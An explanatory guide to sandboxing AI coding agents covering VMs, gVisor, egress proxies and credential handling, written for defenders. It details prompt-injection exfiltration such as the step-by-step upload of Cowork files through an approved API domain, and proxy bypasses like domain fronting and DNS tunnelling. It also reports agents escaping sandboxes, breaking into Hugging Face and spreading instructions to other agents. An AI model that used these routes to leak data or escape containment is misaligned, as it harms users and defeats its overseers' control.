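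An operator can hide most of the start-up delay by starting sandboxes before anyone needs them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes how this works in Agent Sandbox, a project for Kubernetes (a system that runs containers across many machines). The operator writes a template that sets the software image, the resource limits and the choice of gVisor or Kata. Agent Sandbox then uses the template to keep a pool of pods running, where each pod is one or more containers that Kubernetes manages together. When a harness needs a sandbox, it submits a claim and receives a pod that has already started.

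Agent Sandbox advertises low latency but gives no measured time. Idle pods in the pool occupy memory, and if more claims arrive than there are pods, the rest wait for a normal start. The pods also start before the task is known, so the user's project has to be loaded after the claim. Podala Narasimha advises using each sandbox for only one session, because anything left behind could affect the next user.

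Another approach is to save a running sandbox to disk, with its programs already loaded, and restore copies of it. In November 2026, the gVisor project reported restoring a 2 GiB sandbox in 939 milliseconds from disk, or 71 milliseconds if the saved files were already in the host's memory. The host may first have to download the files, which at Vercel, a cloud hosting company, could take from several seconds to tens of seconds. Vercel made these downloads two to five times faster by fetching pieces in parallel.

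### Sharing files and tools with the guest

A virtual machine starts without the user's project, so the developer has to mount the project folder or copy it in. Mounting is more convenient because the user and the agent work on the same files. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, mounts only the folder the user selects and its own `.claude` folder. It can make a mount read-only or allow edits but not deletions.

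Mounting adds host code that must be correct, because a program on the host opens files at the guest's request. Anthropic warns about symbolic links in particular. A project might contain a link named `notes` that points to `~/.ssh`. If the host checks the path before following the link, `notes` looks like part of the project and the guest gets the SSH keys. The host has to follow the link first and then check where it leads.

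If the mount includes a writable `.git` folder, a malicious test script can still edit a Git hook, just as it can in a container that shares the project folder.

Copying the project into the machine can prevent this. Ghosh's Tracekit Box does so but leaves out `.git` and credential files such as `.env`. When the job ends, it returns the changes as a patch. A separate program approves or refuses each file before the user applies the patch to the real project. The agent can't reach the hook, but tests that need `.env` will fail, the agent can't consult the project's history, and the user has an extra step after every job.

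Some of the user's tools also work badly, or not at all, inside a virtual machine. For example, a Linux guest on a Mac cannot run Apple's tools for building iPhone apps. Anthropic at first ran Cowork's local tool servers, programs that give the agent extra abilities, inside the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, they broke when the virtual machine was updated, and some needed a database or another program on the host. Anthropic moved them to the host, so the virtual machine no longer confines them. It also moved the agent's main loop to the host, because Cowork had been unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The code that the agent writes and runs stays inside the virtual machine.

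*SideKernel* (2026) tested how closely five microVM products for coding agents on macOS reproduce normal working conditions. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19 of 23 tests, while SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru each passed 12. SideKernel is the paper's own product, and some of the others have different purposes. Shuru, for example, confines individual tools for an agent that runs on the host. Even the best two products failed four tests, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of "no tradeoff" in Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026).

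### Docker and graphics processors inside the sandbox

Coding agents often need Docker themselves, for example to start a test database. In an ordinary container, a developer could give the agent the host's Docker socket, but that effectively gives the agent control of the host. The developer could instead run a second Docker service inside the container, but that service needs elevated privileges that weaken the container's isolation. A virtual machine avoids the problem because a Docker service inside it can have full privileges over the guest kernel and none over the host's. Docker Sandboxes gives each agent a private Docker service inside a virtual machine. Firecracker does not run on macOS or Windows, so Docker wrote a new virtual machine monitor that uses each system's own hypervisor.

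Graphics processors are harder to share safely because programs reach them through a large driver in the kernel. An ordinary container can use the host's driver directly, which exposes the driver's flaws to the agent. gVisor supports NVIDIA's processors by forwarding a program's requests to the host's driver, so the agent can still reach flaws in the driver despite the Sentry. gVisor's developers also have to update this support as NVIDIA's driver changes, and pkg.go.dev, an index of Go software, lists a gVisor package for tracking those changes.

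Firecracker did not support graphics processors, or passing any physical device to a guest, when AWS released it. A host can usually give a full virtual machine a whole graphics processor, with the driver running in the guest, but then other programs on the host generally can't use it. An agent that trains models may therefore need a different design from one that edits a website.

### What security software cannot see

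Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers, which monitors processes, files and connections for signs of an attack. Security teams evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why this software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. On the host, the whole virtual machine appears as a single process, so if the agent runs a suspicious script, the software can't detect the script or the commands it starts.

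Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs from Cowork, but concedes that reading them afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. A company could also install its security software in the guest, but an attacker who took over the guest kernel could tamper with it. Security software on the host can watch processes in ordinary containers because they run on the host's kernel. gVisor hides the agent's processes from the host, as a virtual machine does, but the Sentry handles every system call and can report those calls to a monitoring tool outside the sandbox.

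### How configuration removes a container's protection

A container protects the host only as well as the options it was started with. A few common options undo most of the protection:

- **Excess privileges:** Docker's `--privileged` option gives a container nearly all of an administrator's powers and access to the host's devices. A command inside can mount the host's disk and change any file on it.
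- **Shared namespaces:** A container that uses the host's process or network namespace can see the host's processes or reach services that accept only local connections.
- **Broad file mounts:** Mounting the whole home folder exposes the SSH key and, if the mount is writable, the shell startup files.
- **Access to the container service:** A command that can reach Docker's socket can tell Docker to start another container with the host's whole disk mounted. In Kubernetes, the access token that a pod receives by default carries a similar risk if the account behind it has broad permissions.

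A stronger boundary does not correct these mistakes. gVisor's `runsc do` command, meant for quick trials, gives the sandbox read access to the host's entire file system by default. The project recommends starting gVisor through Docker for any serious security test.

Kubernetes can automatically reject pods with several of these faults. Podala Narasimha recommends its "restricted" security standard, which blocks privileged pods, host namespaces and mounts of the host's folders. His example sandbox also has no access token, does not run as root, cannot write to its own system files and has limits on processor time and memory.

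A fault in the software that starts containers could launch one without gVisor, so it is worth checking that gVisor is running. The `dmesg` command, which prints the kernel's log, gives a quick indication, because under gVisor the log is fictitious and includes lines such as "Forking spaghetti code".

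## How are an agent's network access and credentials restricted?

A command that can read a folder and connect to the network can also upload that folder, whether it runs inside a microVM or on the developer's own machine. Whatever boundary they choose, developers therefore also have to decide which outside services the agent can reach and which credentials it can use there. Limits on where data can go are called egress controls. They depend on file limits because, as Anthropic points out, an agent that can change any file could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

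OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue, and the issue contains an instruction to run a short script. The script posts the project's latest commit to an outside website. It touches no files outside the project folder, so no rule on file access would stop it.

### No network

The strictest option is to block the agent's commands from reaching any outside network. A developer can do this by running them in an empty network namespace, a container started without a network, or a virtual machine with no network card.

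Blocking an agent's internet access usually makes package installs fail. Codex's cloud version avoids this problem by splitting each task into two phases. Setup scripts install the project's dependencies with full internet access, and then the agent works offline unless the user has enabled access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that secrets configured for the environment are available during setup and removed before the agent starts. A malicious package could still steal them during setup, when it would have access to both the secrets and the internet.

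An agent with "no network" usually still has some contact with the outside, because its harness has to reach the model. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* warns that a cloud session with network access disabled can still communicate with Anthropic's API, which may let data out. Data can also leave through name lookups. To find a website's address, a computer sends the site's name to servers that the site's owner may control, so a program can hide data in the names it looks up. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report by OpenAI that a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot this way. His Tracekit Box looks up names on the host, and the virtual machine can't make lookups.

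### A proxy with a list of domains

Most agents need some of the internet. The usual compromise is a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on the agent's behalf. Suppose `npm install` needs a package:

1. The sandbox blocks direct connections, so npm asks the proxy for a tunnel to `registry.npmjs.org`.
2. The proxy looks for that name on its allowlist. If the name is missing, the proxy refuses or asks the user.
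3. If the name is there, the proxy finds its address and connects.
4. npm and the registry exchange encrypted data through the tunnel, which the proxy passes along without reading.

The list has to contain names because the addresses behind them change. Podala Narasimha notes that the standard Kubernetes network rules are insufficient because they work on addresses.

The proxy also has to be the agent's only route to the network. Programs usually learn about a proxy from environment variables, and some ignore them. Anthropic gives the example of `fetch()` in Node.js, which connects directly by default. *Permission Denied*, a test of coding agents in restricted environments, adds a firewall rule that rejects any traffic from the agent's user that skips the proxy, so a program that ignores the variables can't connect. Codex has separate settings for network access and the proxy, so a user who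 turns on only network access gives commands unrestricted access to the network.

A program may be able to get around the name check because the proxy relies on the name the program gives it. A large hosting company may serve thousands of sites from the same addresses, so a program can ask for a tunnel to an approved site and then send an encrypted request for a different site on the same servers. This is called domain fronting, and Anthropic acknowledges that its default proxy is vulnerable to it. Tracekit Box also checks the server name that a program sends unencrypted at the start of an encrypted connection. This catches some cases, but the proxy can detect a mismatch in the encrypted request itself only if it decrypts the connection.

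In DNS rebinding, the owner of a domain changes its address between steps 2 and 3, after the proxy has checked it, for example to that of a private service on the company's network. Codex checks for private addresses, but OpenAI says this only reduces the risk. Tracekit Box connects to the exact address it checked. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock looks up each permitted name once at the start and keeps that address.

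In practice, the bigger problem is the length of the list of allowed domains. A coding agent may need packages from dozens of registries. *Permission Denied* (2026) used a list of 205 domains, adapted from the defaults of Claude Code on the web. OpenAI's preset for common dependencies has about 70 entries, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. Wildcards make a list even broader. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that `*.amazonaws.com` covers storage that any AWS customer, including an attacker, can register.

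### Rules on the method and path of a request

A list of allowed domains doesn't distinguish between downloading from a site and uploading to it, but rules on individual requests can. For example, Codex's cloud version can permit only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods that programs normally use to fetch information, and block POST, which sends it. This setting would have stopped the script in OpenAI's example even if the attacker's website had been on the list. Sandlock can also restrict the path, so a developer could let an agent read one section of a site and nothing else.

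Encryption makes these rules harder to enforce. The method and path of a web request are encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, check it and encrypt it again. To do that, it presents its own certificate in place of the website's, and the programs in the sandbox have to be set up to trust that certificate. Sandlock makes decryption optional, and without it, only the rules on destinations apply to encrypted connections.

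Blocking POST doesn't stop every leak, since a GET request can carry data in its web address. PromptArmor's example is docs.google.com, which companies often permit so that an agent can read documents. The same domain hosts Google Forms, and an attacker can build a link that submits a form through a GET request.

### Open access with logging

The loosest option is to allow every request and log it. The log may help a security team work out what happened, but only after the data has leaked. Anthropic adds that the log may not reveal the leak, because data sent through a service the agent was authorised to use appears as an ordinary successful request, even if injected instructions led the agent to send it.

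Logging network connections without restricting them is reasonable only if the environment contains nothing worth stealing, and even then the agent can damage other people's systems. Logging works better alongside an allowlist, because a refused connection then means either that something is wrong or that the list is missing a domain.

### How data left Claude Cowork through an approved domain

The allowlist for Cowork's virtual machine included api.anthropic.com, since Cowork can't function without Anthropic's models. An outside party reported to Anthropic that an attacker could use this to steal files:

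1. The attacker gets a malicious file into the folder that the user has shared with Cowork. It contains hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude reads the file and follows the instructions, which tell it to read other files in the folder.
3. Claude uploads those files through Anthropic's Files API, using the attacker's key.
4. The proxy checks the destination, finds api.anthropic.com on the list and lets the request through.
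5. The files arrive in the attacker's account.

The virtual machine worked as designed throughout. The proxy checked which service would receive the request, but not whose account at that service. Keeping the user's credentials out of the virtual machine did not help either, because the attacker supplied a different credential.

Anthropic fixed this with another proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. It passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf, which would be another way to get data out.

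The check has to happen on the user's side because an upload from Cowork with the attacker's key looks the same to Anthropic's servers as one from the attacker's own computer. But a proxy inside the virtual machine is closer to the agent, so code that took over the guest's kernel might be able to tamper with it.

Anthropic now recommends treating each allowlist entry as a grant of capabilities, because the agent can use every function available at that domain. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Permitting github.com so that an agent can download code also lets it post comments and, with a suitable credential, publish a repository. Ghosh notes that Go's official package proxy fetches modules from other sites on request, so it can relay project data to a site that isn't on the list.

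Before adding a domain to the allowlist, it helps to check whether a stranger could receive data there. If so, a rule that also ties requests to one account, as Anthropic's now does, is much safer than one that checks only the domain name.

### Why only file and network limits could stop the phishing exercise

In Anthropic's internal exercise of February 2026, an employee pasted a colleague's prompt into Claude Code, and in 24 of 25 runs Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The defences in the model were nearly useless against this prompt, but all 25 runs used the same one, so the exercise doesn't measure how often other prompts would work.

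Those defences had nothing unusual to detect because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic notes that a human contractor given the same script would have acted the same way. An approval prompt would have gone to the employee, who already believed the task was legitimate.

Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment hold in this situation. These limits work even if nobody notices the deception. The agent can't upload credentials from `~/.aws` if its commands can't read that directory or can't reach the attacker's server, whatever the prompt said.

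Whether these limits work depends on how they are configured, though. Claude Code's sandbox leaves `~/.aws` readable by default, and an employee who has just pasted in the request might well approve the connection to a new domain. An administrator would need to set limits that the employee can't waive. The network limit would also fail if the attacker received the data at an approved domain. For example, a team that uses AWS may have permitted `*.amazonaws.com`, where the attacker can also rent storage.

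The prompt nearly became a hazard again when researchers posted it in Anthropic's Slack for discussion. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the researchers added a marker to the thread that would let them notice if an agent picked it up.

### How an agent can use credentials it cannot read

Agents often need credentials for legitimate work, such as pushing code to GitHub, and developers commonly supply them as files or environment variables. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) points out that an agent that holds a key can reveal it as well as use it. An API key works for anyone who presents it, so whoever steals a copy gets the same access as the agent.

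The alternative is to keep the key outside the environment and have a proxy add it to approved requests. Claude Code on the web does this for Git:

1. Git, running inside the virtual machine, sends its request to the proxy with a credential made for this purpose.
2. The proxy verifies the credential and checks the operation.
3. The proxy replaces the credential with the user's real GitHub token and forwards the request to GitHub.

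A malicious test script can steal the first credential but never the token.

The checks at step 2 have changed. In October 2025, Anthropic said the proxy made sure the agent pushed only to the configured branch. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the proxy does not limit which branches a push can update, but it blocks branch deletions and tag pushes, and it rejects API requests for repositories not attached to the session. Anyone who relied on the earlier check should set up branch protection on GitHub.

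For other services, users can store a key as a "network secret" and list the hosts it is for. A proxy adds the key after the request has left the virtual machine. Storing a key this way also generally lets the session reach those hosts, even if its network settings would otherwise block them.

Tracekit Box gives software placeholders instead of real keys, so ordinary software that expects a key can run unchanged. For a GitHub token, the software receives a string that starts with `tkbox_GH_` and ends in 32 random-looking characters, which it sends as if it were the token. The proxy on the host machine swaps in the real token only if the request is going to the exact destination host the user named and the placeholder is in the right header. The proxy blocks the placeholder in any other traffic it can read. It also removes the real token from replies, in case the service repeats it.

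To make the swap, the proxy has to decrypt traffic to those hosts, which requires setting up certificates. Ghosh reports that the system passed all 13 end-to-end checks, including swapping a secret for the right host and blocking it in the wrong header. These are the developer's own tests of a first version, and they provide little evidence of how it would fare against a skilled attacker.

Sometimes the environment must contain a working credential, which should then have few permissions and be quick to revoke. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain and gives the virtual machine a session token with reduced permissions, which can be revoked without affecting the user's credentials. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* similarly recommends that developers who build their own agents give the environment a key that can only connect it to OpenAI's service, and keep the application's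 main key outside. It states that the agent's code can read the key inside the environment.

None of these methods stops an agent from misusing a credential through the proxy. If the real token allows deleting a repository and the proxy doesn't check for deletions, the agent can delete the repository without ever seeing the token. Podala Narasimha's design for Kubernetes reduces this risk by giving the agent no route to the cluster's control server. The agent has to ask separate tool servers, which hold the credentials and offer particular actions. Jin and colleagues propose the same approach for web requests and remote logins, where the agent gets permission for a narrow action and can't pass that permission on. They have built a prototype and set out a plan for evaluating it.

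### OpenAI's rules for its own use of Codex

OpenAI (2026) described in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* how it restricts Codex for its own staff. It does not allow open-ended outbound access. The configuration it published has these network rules:

- **Allowed without asking:** Microsoft's login service and every subdomain of openai.com.
- **Always blocked:** pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text.
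- **Any other domain:** requires approval.
- **Local services:** Codex may connect to programs on the developer's own machine.
- **Web search:** Codex gets results from OpenAI's stored copy of the web instead of visiting live pages.

Administrators set these restrictions as requirements that users can't override. Codex keeps its login credentials in the operating system's keychain, and staff can sign in only through OpenAI's company workspace. Codex also logs each connection that the proxy allows or refuses. When security software raises an alert, another AI system reads these logs alongside the user's original request and passes its analysis to the security team.

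The list of allowed domains is far shorter than the presets OpenAI offers its customers, so approvals matter more. OpenAI uses a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model can approve low-risk requests. This saves staff from constant prompts, but it means a model sometimes decides whether a connection goes ahead.

Permitting all of openai.com also raises the same question as the Cowork case, because the published rules check the destination and would not, on their own, distinguish an upload to OpenAI's account from one to an attacker's account on the same service.

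Some commands bypass the network rules because OpenAI lets them run outside the sandbox without approval. One published rule allows this for `kubectl get`, which engineers use to inspect a Kubernetes cluster. It can also print the passwords and keys stored in the cluster if the engineer's account has access to them and no other rule blocks the command.

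## Where do the limits fail?

The limits described so far can fail in four ways, each with its own remedy. Suppose a developer has blocked the agent's commands from reading the SSH key and from connecting to all but a few domains. A malicious test script could still do harm if any of these things went wrong:

| What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel or virtual machine has a flaw | The script reads the key despite a correct rule | Install fixes quickly, expose less code, add a layer with its own kernel |
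| The configuration is faulty | Somebody mounted the whole home folder, key included | Test the limits from inside |
| The agent misuses something the policy permits | The script uploads the source code to an approved domain | Permit narrower actions |
| Trusted software outside the boundary acts on what the agent wrote | The developer's editor runs a program that the script has altered | Confine that software too, or stop the agent from changing what it runs |

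### Flaws in the kernel or the virtual machine

Two recent tests measured how well boundaries hold against a model that is trying to escape. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) planted a known weakness in each of 18 container set-ups. In their newest results, the boundary held in 14 of about 90 runs against Claude Mythos Preview, and in 30 to 32 against each of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a test in which GPT 5.6-Cyber attacked an ordinary virtual machine in three rounds. By the company's count, the boundary failed in all three.

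The container results come from SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark the UK AI Security Institute helped build. In the benchmark's first version, from March 2026, the boundary held against the best models in about half the runs. The newer models also had up to 40 times as much text to work with per attempt, so better models account for only part of the change. The sandbox had crashed in all 14 runs where Mythos Preview failed. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure for the model because, in a real deployment, a crash would attract attention and end the attempt.

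These results don't show how likely a well-maintained container is to fail. Every set-up had a deliberate weakness, the models were told to get out, and nobody was monitoring them.

The Trail of Bits test involved one engineer, one machine and one model. The engineer reported that the first round ended when the host crashed, before the model had completed an escape. The model also attacked Firecracker. It crashed the host but did not escape, though it might have with more time.

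Trail of Bits recommends that defenders run a Linux distribution that delivers updates quickly, because slower ones can lag behind published fixes. It also recommends choosing virtualisation software built to expose little code and turning off features the agent doesn't need. Defenders should also limit how long an agent can run and give it a fresh environment each time.

Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a virtual machine as the minimum and put a container inside it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also recommends a separate kernel, but its mandatory controls are limits on network access, writes outside the project and writes to configuration files. The guidance is mainly about prompt injection, and an injected instruction can often do damage without exploiting a kernel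 flaw.

### Why two layers on one kernel add little

Separate kernels matter because one flaw in a kernel can defeat every layer that depends on it. The following numbers are invented to show the size of the effect.

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of finding a usable flaw in any given kernel, and a 5% chance of finding one in each layer's own code or configuration, such as a mistake in a filter. All these chances are independent. A single layer fails if the attacker finds either kind of flaw, so its chance of failure is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%.

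With two layers on separate kernels, the attacker has to defeat each one independently, so the attacker's chance of success is 0.0975² ≈ 0.95%. If the layers share a kernel, a kernel flaw defeats both at once. If the kernel has no such flaw, the attacker has to find a weak point in each layer. The chance of success is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05² ≈ 5.24%, more than five times as high.

| Number of layers | All fail, one shared kernel | All fail, separate kernels |
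|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.75% | 9.75% |
| 2 | 5.24% | 0.95% |
| 3 | 5.01% | 0.09% |

Suppose a kernel fails with probability *k*, each layer's own part fails with probability *p*, and these failures are independent. If *n* layers share one kernel, the chance that they all fail is *k* + (1 − *k*)*p*ⁿ, which never falls below *k* however many layers are added. If each layer has its own kernel, the chance is [1 − (1 − *k*)(1 − *p*)]ⁿ.

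When Codex runs its bubblewrap sandbox inside a Docker container, both layers depend on the host's kernel. The second layer helps against mistakes in the first, but it adds almost nothing against a kernel flaw. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms, and Anthropic says that only two would still work if an agent gained full control inside the machine. The guest's own kernel enforces the other four, so they should count as roughly one layer.

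Real layers are rarely as independent as those in the right-hand column. The guest and the host may both run Linux and have the same flaw, or the same administrator may be late to update both. The benefit of a second kernel is probably between the two columns.

### Faulty configuration

In SandboxEscapeBench, the models did best where the weakness was a common configuration mistake of the kind already described for containers. Marchand and colleagues observe that such mistakes arise in developer tools and fast-moving agent prototypes. Specialists can easily make them too. While building the benchmark, the researchers had to close four unintended escape routes that models had discovered.

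Limits can also fail because people set them up wrongly. Willison (2026), a programmer who has written extensively about sandboxes, quotes Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner. In six runs, Claude treated real systems on the internet as part of the exercise, and it compromised real organisations. Willison also quotes the technology chief of Modal, a company that hosts sandboxes, who said that a customer had let anyone on the internet run code in theirs, but that Modal's isolation was not compromised.

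The policy itself can also be wrong. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers, including one that tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Saltzer and Schroeder predicted this weakness in lists of prohibitions. Rashidi also found that all the enforcement mechanisms in the survey assume an honest policy author, and none deals with mistakes in the policy.

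The remedy is to test the limits from where the agent runs. In a column for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, head of the security company Pillar Security, advises teams to check that the system stops attempted violations, and to repeat the tests whenever the model, tools or permissions change. For a coding agent, a team could run a harmless script inside the sandbox that tries to read a dummy key, edit a Git hook and connect to an unlisted server. All three attempts should fail. A simple connection test from inside the environment could have revealed Anthropic's mistake before any model ran.

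Such tests cover only the paths somebody thought to try. They also can't show that the policy is right, so a second person should review the list of what the agent may do.

### Harmful use of something permitted

An agent can do harm without crossing any boundary, as when Cowork uploaded a user's files through an approved domain. It may also do more than the user wanted. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. A sandbox would permit many of these actions because they use access that the agent needs for its job.

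The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes between what an agent can reach and what it may do there. It recommends tying each permission to a particular user, action, resource and condition, and letting an agent pass on only permissions narrower than its own. Karliner gives the example of an agent that reconciles invoices. It may need to read financial records and suggest corrections, but changing a supplier's bank details should require separate authorisation, even if the agent concludes that the change would fix a discrepancy.

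Some rules also depend on what the agent has already done. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an open-source sandbox from AWS that supports such rules. On a Mac, the sandbox uses Seatbelt to confine the agent, so that shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic must pass through checkpoints. Every checkpoint uses the same policy engine and adds to the same history. A developer can therefore block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a folder of customer data, whether it read the data with a shell command or a Python script. Sandlock could not directly enforce this rule, which is the two-state policy from Schneider's work. Other rules can allow `git push` only after the tests pass, or cap payments at $100 a day.

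If the developer grants the agent direct access to a file, the operating system handles reads and writes without involving the policy engine. The engine's history then omits them, so rules that depend on that file won't work. To enforce those rules, the developer has to leave the file off the direct-access list and make the agent go through the checkpoints.

Marc Brooker of AWS concedes that this design has more code that must be correct, including complex interpreters, and that bugs in it could let an agent bypass the policy. Developers who want finer control over permitted actions therefore have to accept more code that an agent could exploit. Brooker also says that the rules can look hard to read and write, but that coding agents already write them well. Someone still has to check the policies that agents write to restrict other agents.

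### Trusted software that acts on the agent's work

An altered Git hook is only one way an agent's work can run outside the sandbox. Karliner's team presented seven cases from popular coding tools in which trusted software outside the intended boundary caused it to fail, but his column gives no count of cases in which it held. He concludes that the boundary has to include every system that receives, trusts or acts on the agent's output.

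OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that Codex can cause code to run outside its sandbox. Many projects keep a copy of Prettier, a program that formats code, in a folder that the agent can write to. If the agent altered that copy, an editor set to run Prettier on every save would run the altered program outside the sandbox. The developer might not notice the change, because Git often ignores the folder.

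Codex makes `.git` read-only, but doing the same to the package folder would break package installs. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the editor and everything it starts, ideally under a separate user account. This covers programs that nobody thought to list, but the editor may lose access to files and tools the developer relies on.

The same problem arises when a stranger, rather than the agent, wrote the file. When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. A project can include a settings file with hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically. Claude Code used to read this file during startup, before asking. A developer who downloaded a project just to review a proposed change could therefore run an attacker's command by starting Claude Code.

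Anthropic says three of the vulnerability reports it received between mid-2025 and January 2026 involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. Rashidi lists two published Claude Code flaws from this stage of startup. One could let a project's code run before the user accepted the trust prompt, and the other could leak data, including Anthropic API keys. Anthropic fixed them in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65.

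The fix in each of Anthropic's three cases was to wait for the user's agreement before reading or running the project's configuration. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation already called for checks during startup. Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and listening for local connections with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

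### The parts that developers build themselves

Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors in its products have been dependable, while the proxy it built to enforce the network allowlist failed. It says the oldest lesson in security is that the weakest layer is the one you built yourself. Skilled attackers have spent years testing standard components, but not a company's own additions. For this reason, Anthropic had concentrated its review for claude.ai on the newer parts.

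The trust-prompt flaws support this lesson because they were in Claude Code's own startup code. The proxy is a weaker example because the mistake was in its policy, so a standard proxy with the same list would also have allowed the Cowork upload.

Anthropic published this account in May 2026. Three months later, standard virtual machine software did fail in the Trail of Bits test. QEMU failed, but Firecracker, which is newer and much smaller, did not. A long record of use is good evidence about past attackers, but weaker evidence about a model that can search the same code for hours. The amount of code exposed to the agent also matters, as Anderson argued in 1972.

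Developers should still prefer standard components for isolation, and spend most of their review on the code that connects them. They often have to write some of that code themselves. Anthropic fixed the approved-domain problem with another custom proxy, because the rule it needed was specific to its own service.

### Can sandboxing contain a highly capable agent?

This question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Trail of Bits rejected off-the-shelf virtual machines for models with strong hacking skills, but it recommended Firecracker as a place to start. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) introduced these findings with the words "It won't work", which goes further than the test did.

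Green (2026) points out in his essay *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that isolating agents individually doesn't stop them from influencing one another. In the OpenAI incidents, agents in separate sandboxes left instructions in a shared store of software packages, and those instructions changed what other agents did. Green says personal agents will share email, Slack and documents in the same way, which could let malicious instructions spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. He cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on such instructions, but says nobody has yet seen this happen outside a test.

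A stronger virtual machine would not solve this, because the agents use a channel that their developers have permitted. Developers could give each test agent its own package store. But an assistant that can't read shared email or documents is much less useful, so its developers will probably keep that channel open and have to control what passes through it.

Others blame the particular sandboxes that failed. Willison quotes Thomas Ptacek, who believes that a freely available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could escape and attack most networks in the same way. Ptacek thinks the incident surprised only people who assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. Alderson had expected poorly configured sandboxes to be a problem for ordinary users, and thinks the escapes may reveal something about how the leading AI companies approach security.

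The chief executive of Coder, a software company, makes the fullest case for this view in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*. He uses a public scale that rates each part of a sandbox from 0 to 4:

- **0:** There is no enforcement.
- **1:** The agent's programs can ignore the limit.
- **2:** Software enforces the limit, but an operator could reconfigure it.
- **3:** The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can undo it once it is applied.
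- **4:** The protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

He rates OpenAI's network limit at 2 and its handling of credentials at 0 or 1, and argues that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. This is plausible, but he also says OpenAI disclosed too little for him to score most of the environment. The scale measures how a limit works, not how many flaws its code contains, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold.

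The Trail of Bits test partly supports this view. The engineer's machine ran an older Linux distribution with some processor protections switched off, so it was not well constructed. Before the third round, though, he rebuilt the virtual machine software from the newest source with only the features he needed, which is more than most developers would do, and the boundary still failed.

James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, takes a position between the two. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he argues that researchers need to build stronger sandboxes. He and two colleagues have proposed one called Guillotine. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes it as a hypervisor that isolates powerful models from outside networks, enforces limits through hardware, and has fail-safes like those of a nuclear plant. This design might suit a laboratory studying a dangerous model,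 but a coding agent that has to install packages and push code would need some of the connections that Guillotine removes.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of failure as the same. A better-built sandbox can prevent most configuration mistakes and make flaws in the kernel or virtual machine harder to reach, but it can't determine whether an upload to an approved service is legitimate or whether the code an agent hands back is safe to run. OpenAI says this is why it relies on training as well as the sandbox. In April 2026, Anthropic didn't release Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the potential damage too great, even though its products already used gVisor, virtual machines and network controls.

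## How do developers choose a mechanism for a given agent?

A few facts about an agent usually rule out most mechanisms before anyone needs to compare start-up times or prices. It helps to establish them in this order:

1. What needs protection?
2. Whose machine does the agent run on?
3. Do strangers share that machine?
4. Which files and tools does the task need?
5. Can the user judge whether a command is safe?
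6. Which platforms must the agent support?
7. What does each remaining option cost?

Developers consider overhead last because a low-overhead mechanism is no use if it fails to protect the right thing. A service that runs strangers' code, for example, has to protect its customers from one another, even if a lighter mechanism would be faster.

### How each answer narrows the choice

*SideKernel* explains that a boundary can protect in two directions. It can protect the user's files and programs on the host from the agent, and it can protect data inside the sandbox from theft and other people's systems from attack over the network. A microVM with open network access protects the host but not the confidential documents mounted inside it.

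How much protection an agent needs also depends on its job. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) thinks off-the-shelf sandboxes may be enough for a coding agent on a laptop. For tests of a model's hacking skills, he wants many nested layers with monitoring throughout, because an escape could harm people uninvolved in the test.

On a developer's own laptop, the sandbox runs on the same machine as the SSH keys and cloud credentials it is meant to protect. It also has to work without administrator rights, which developers often can't use freely, as Wang and Zheng note. On a company's server, the operator chooses the kernel and the hardware, and the user's home folder isn't on the machine.

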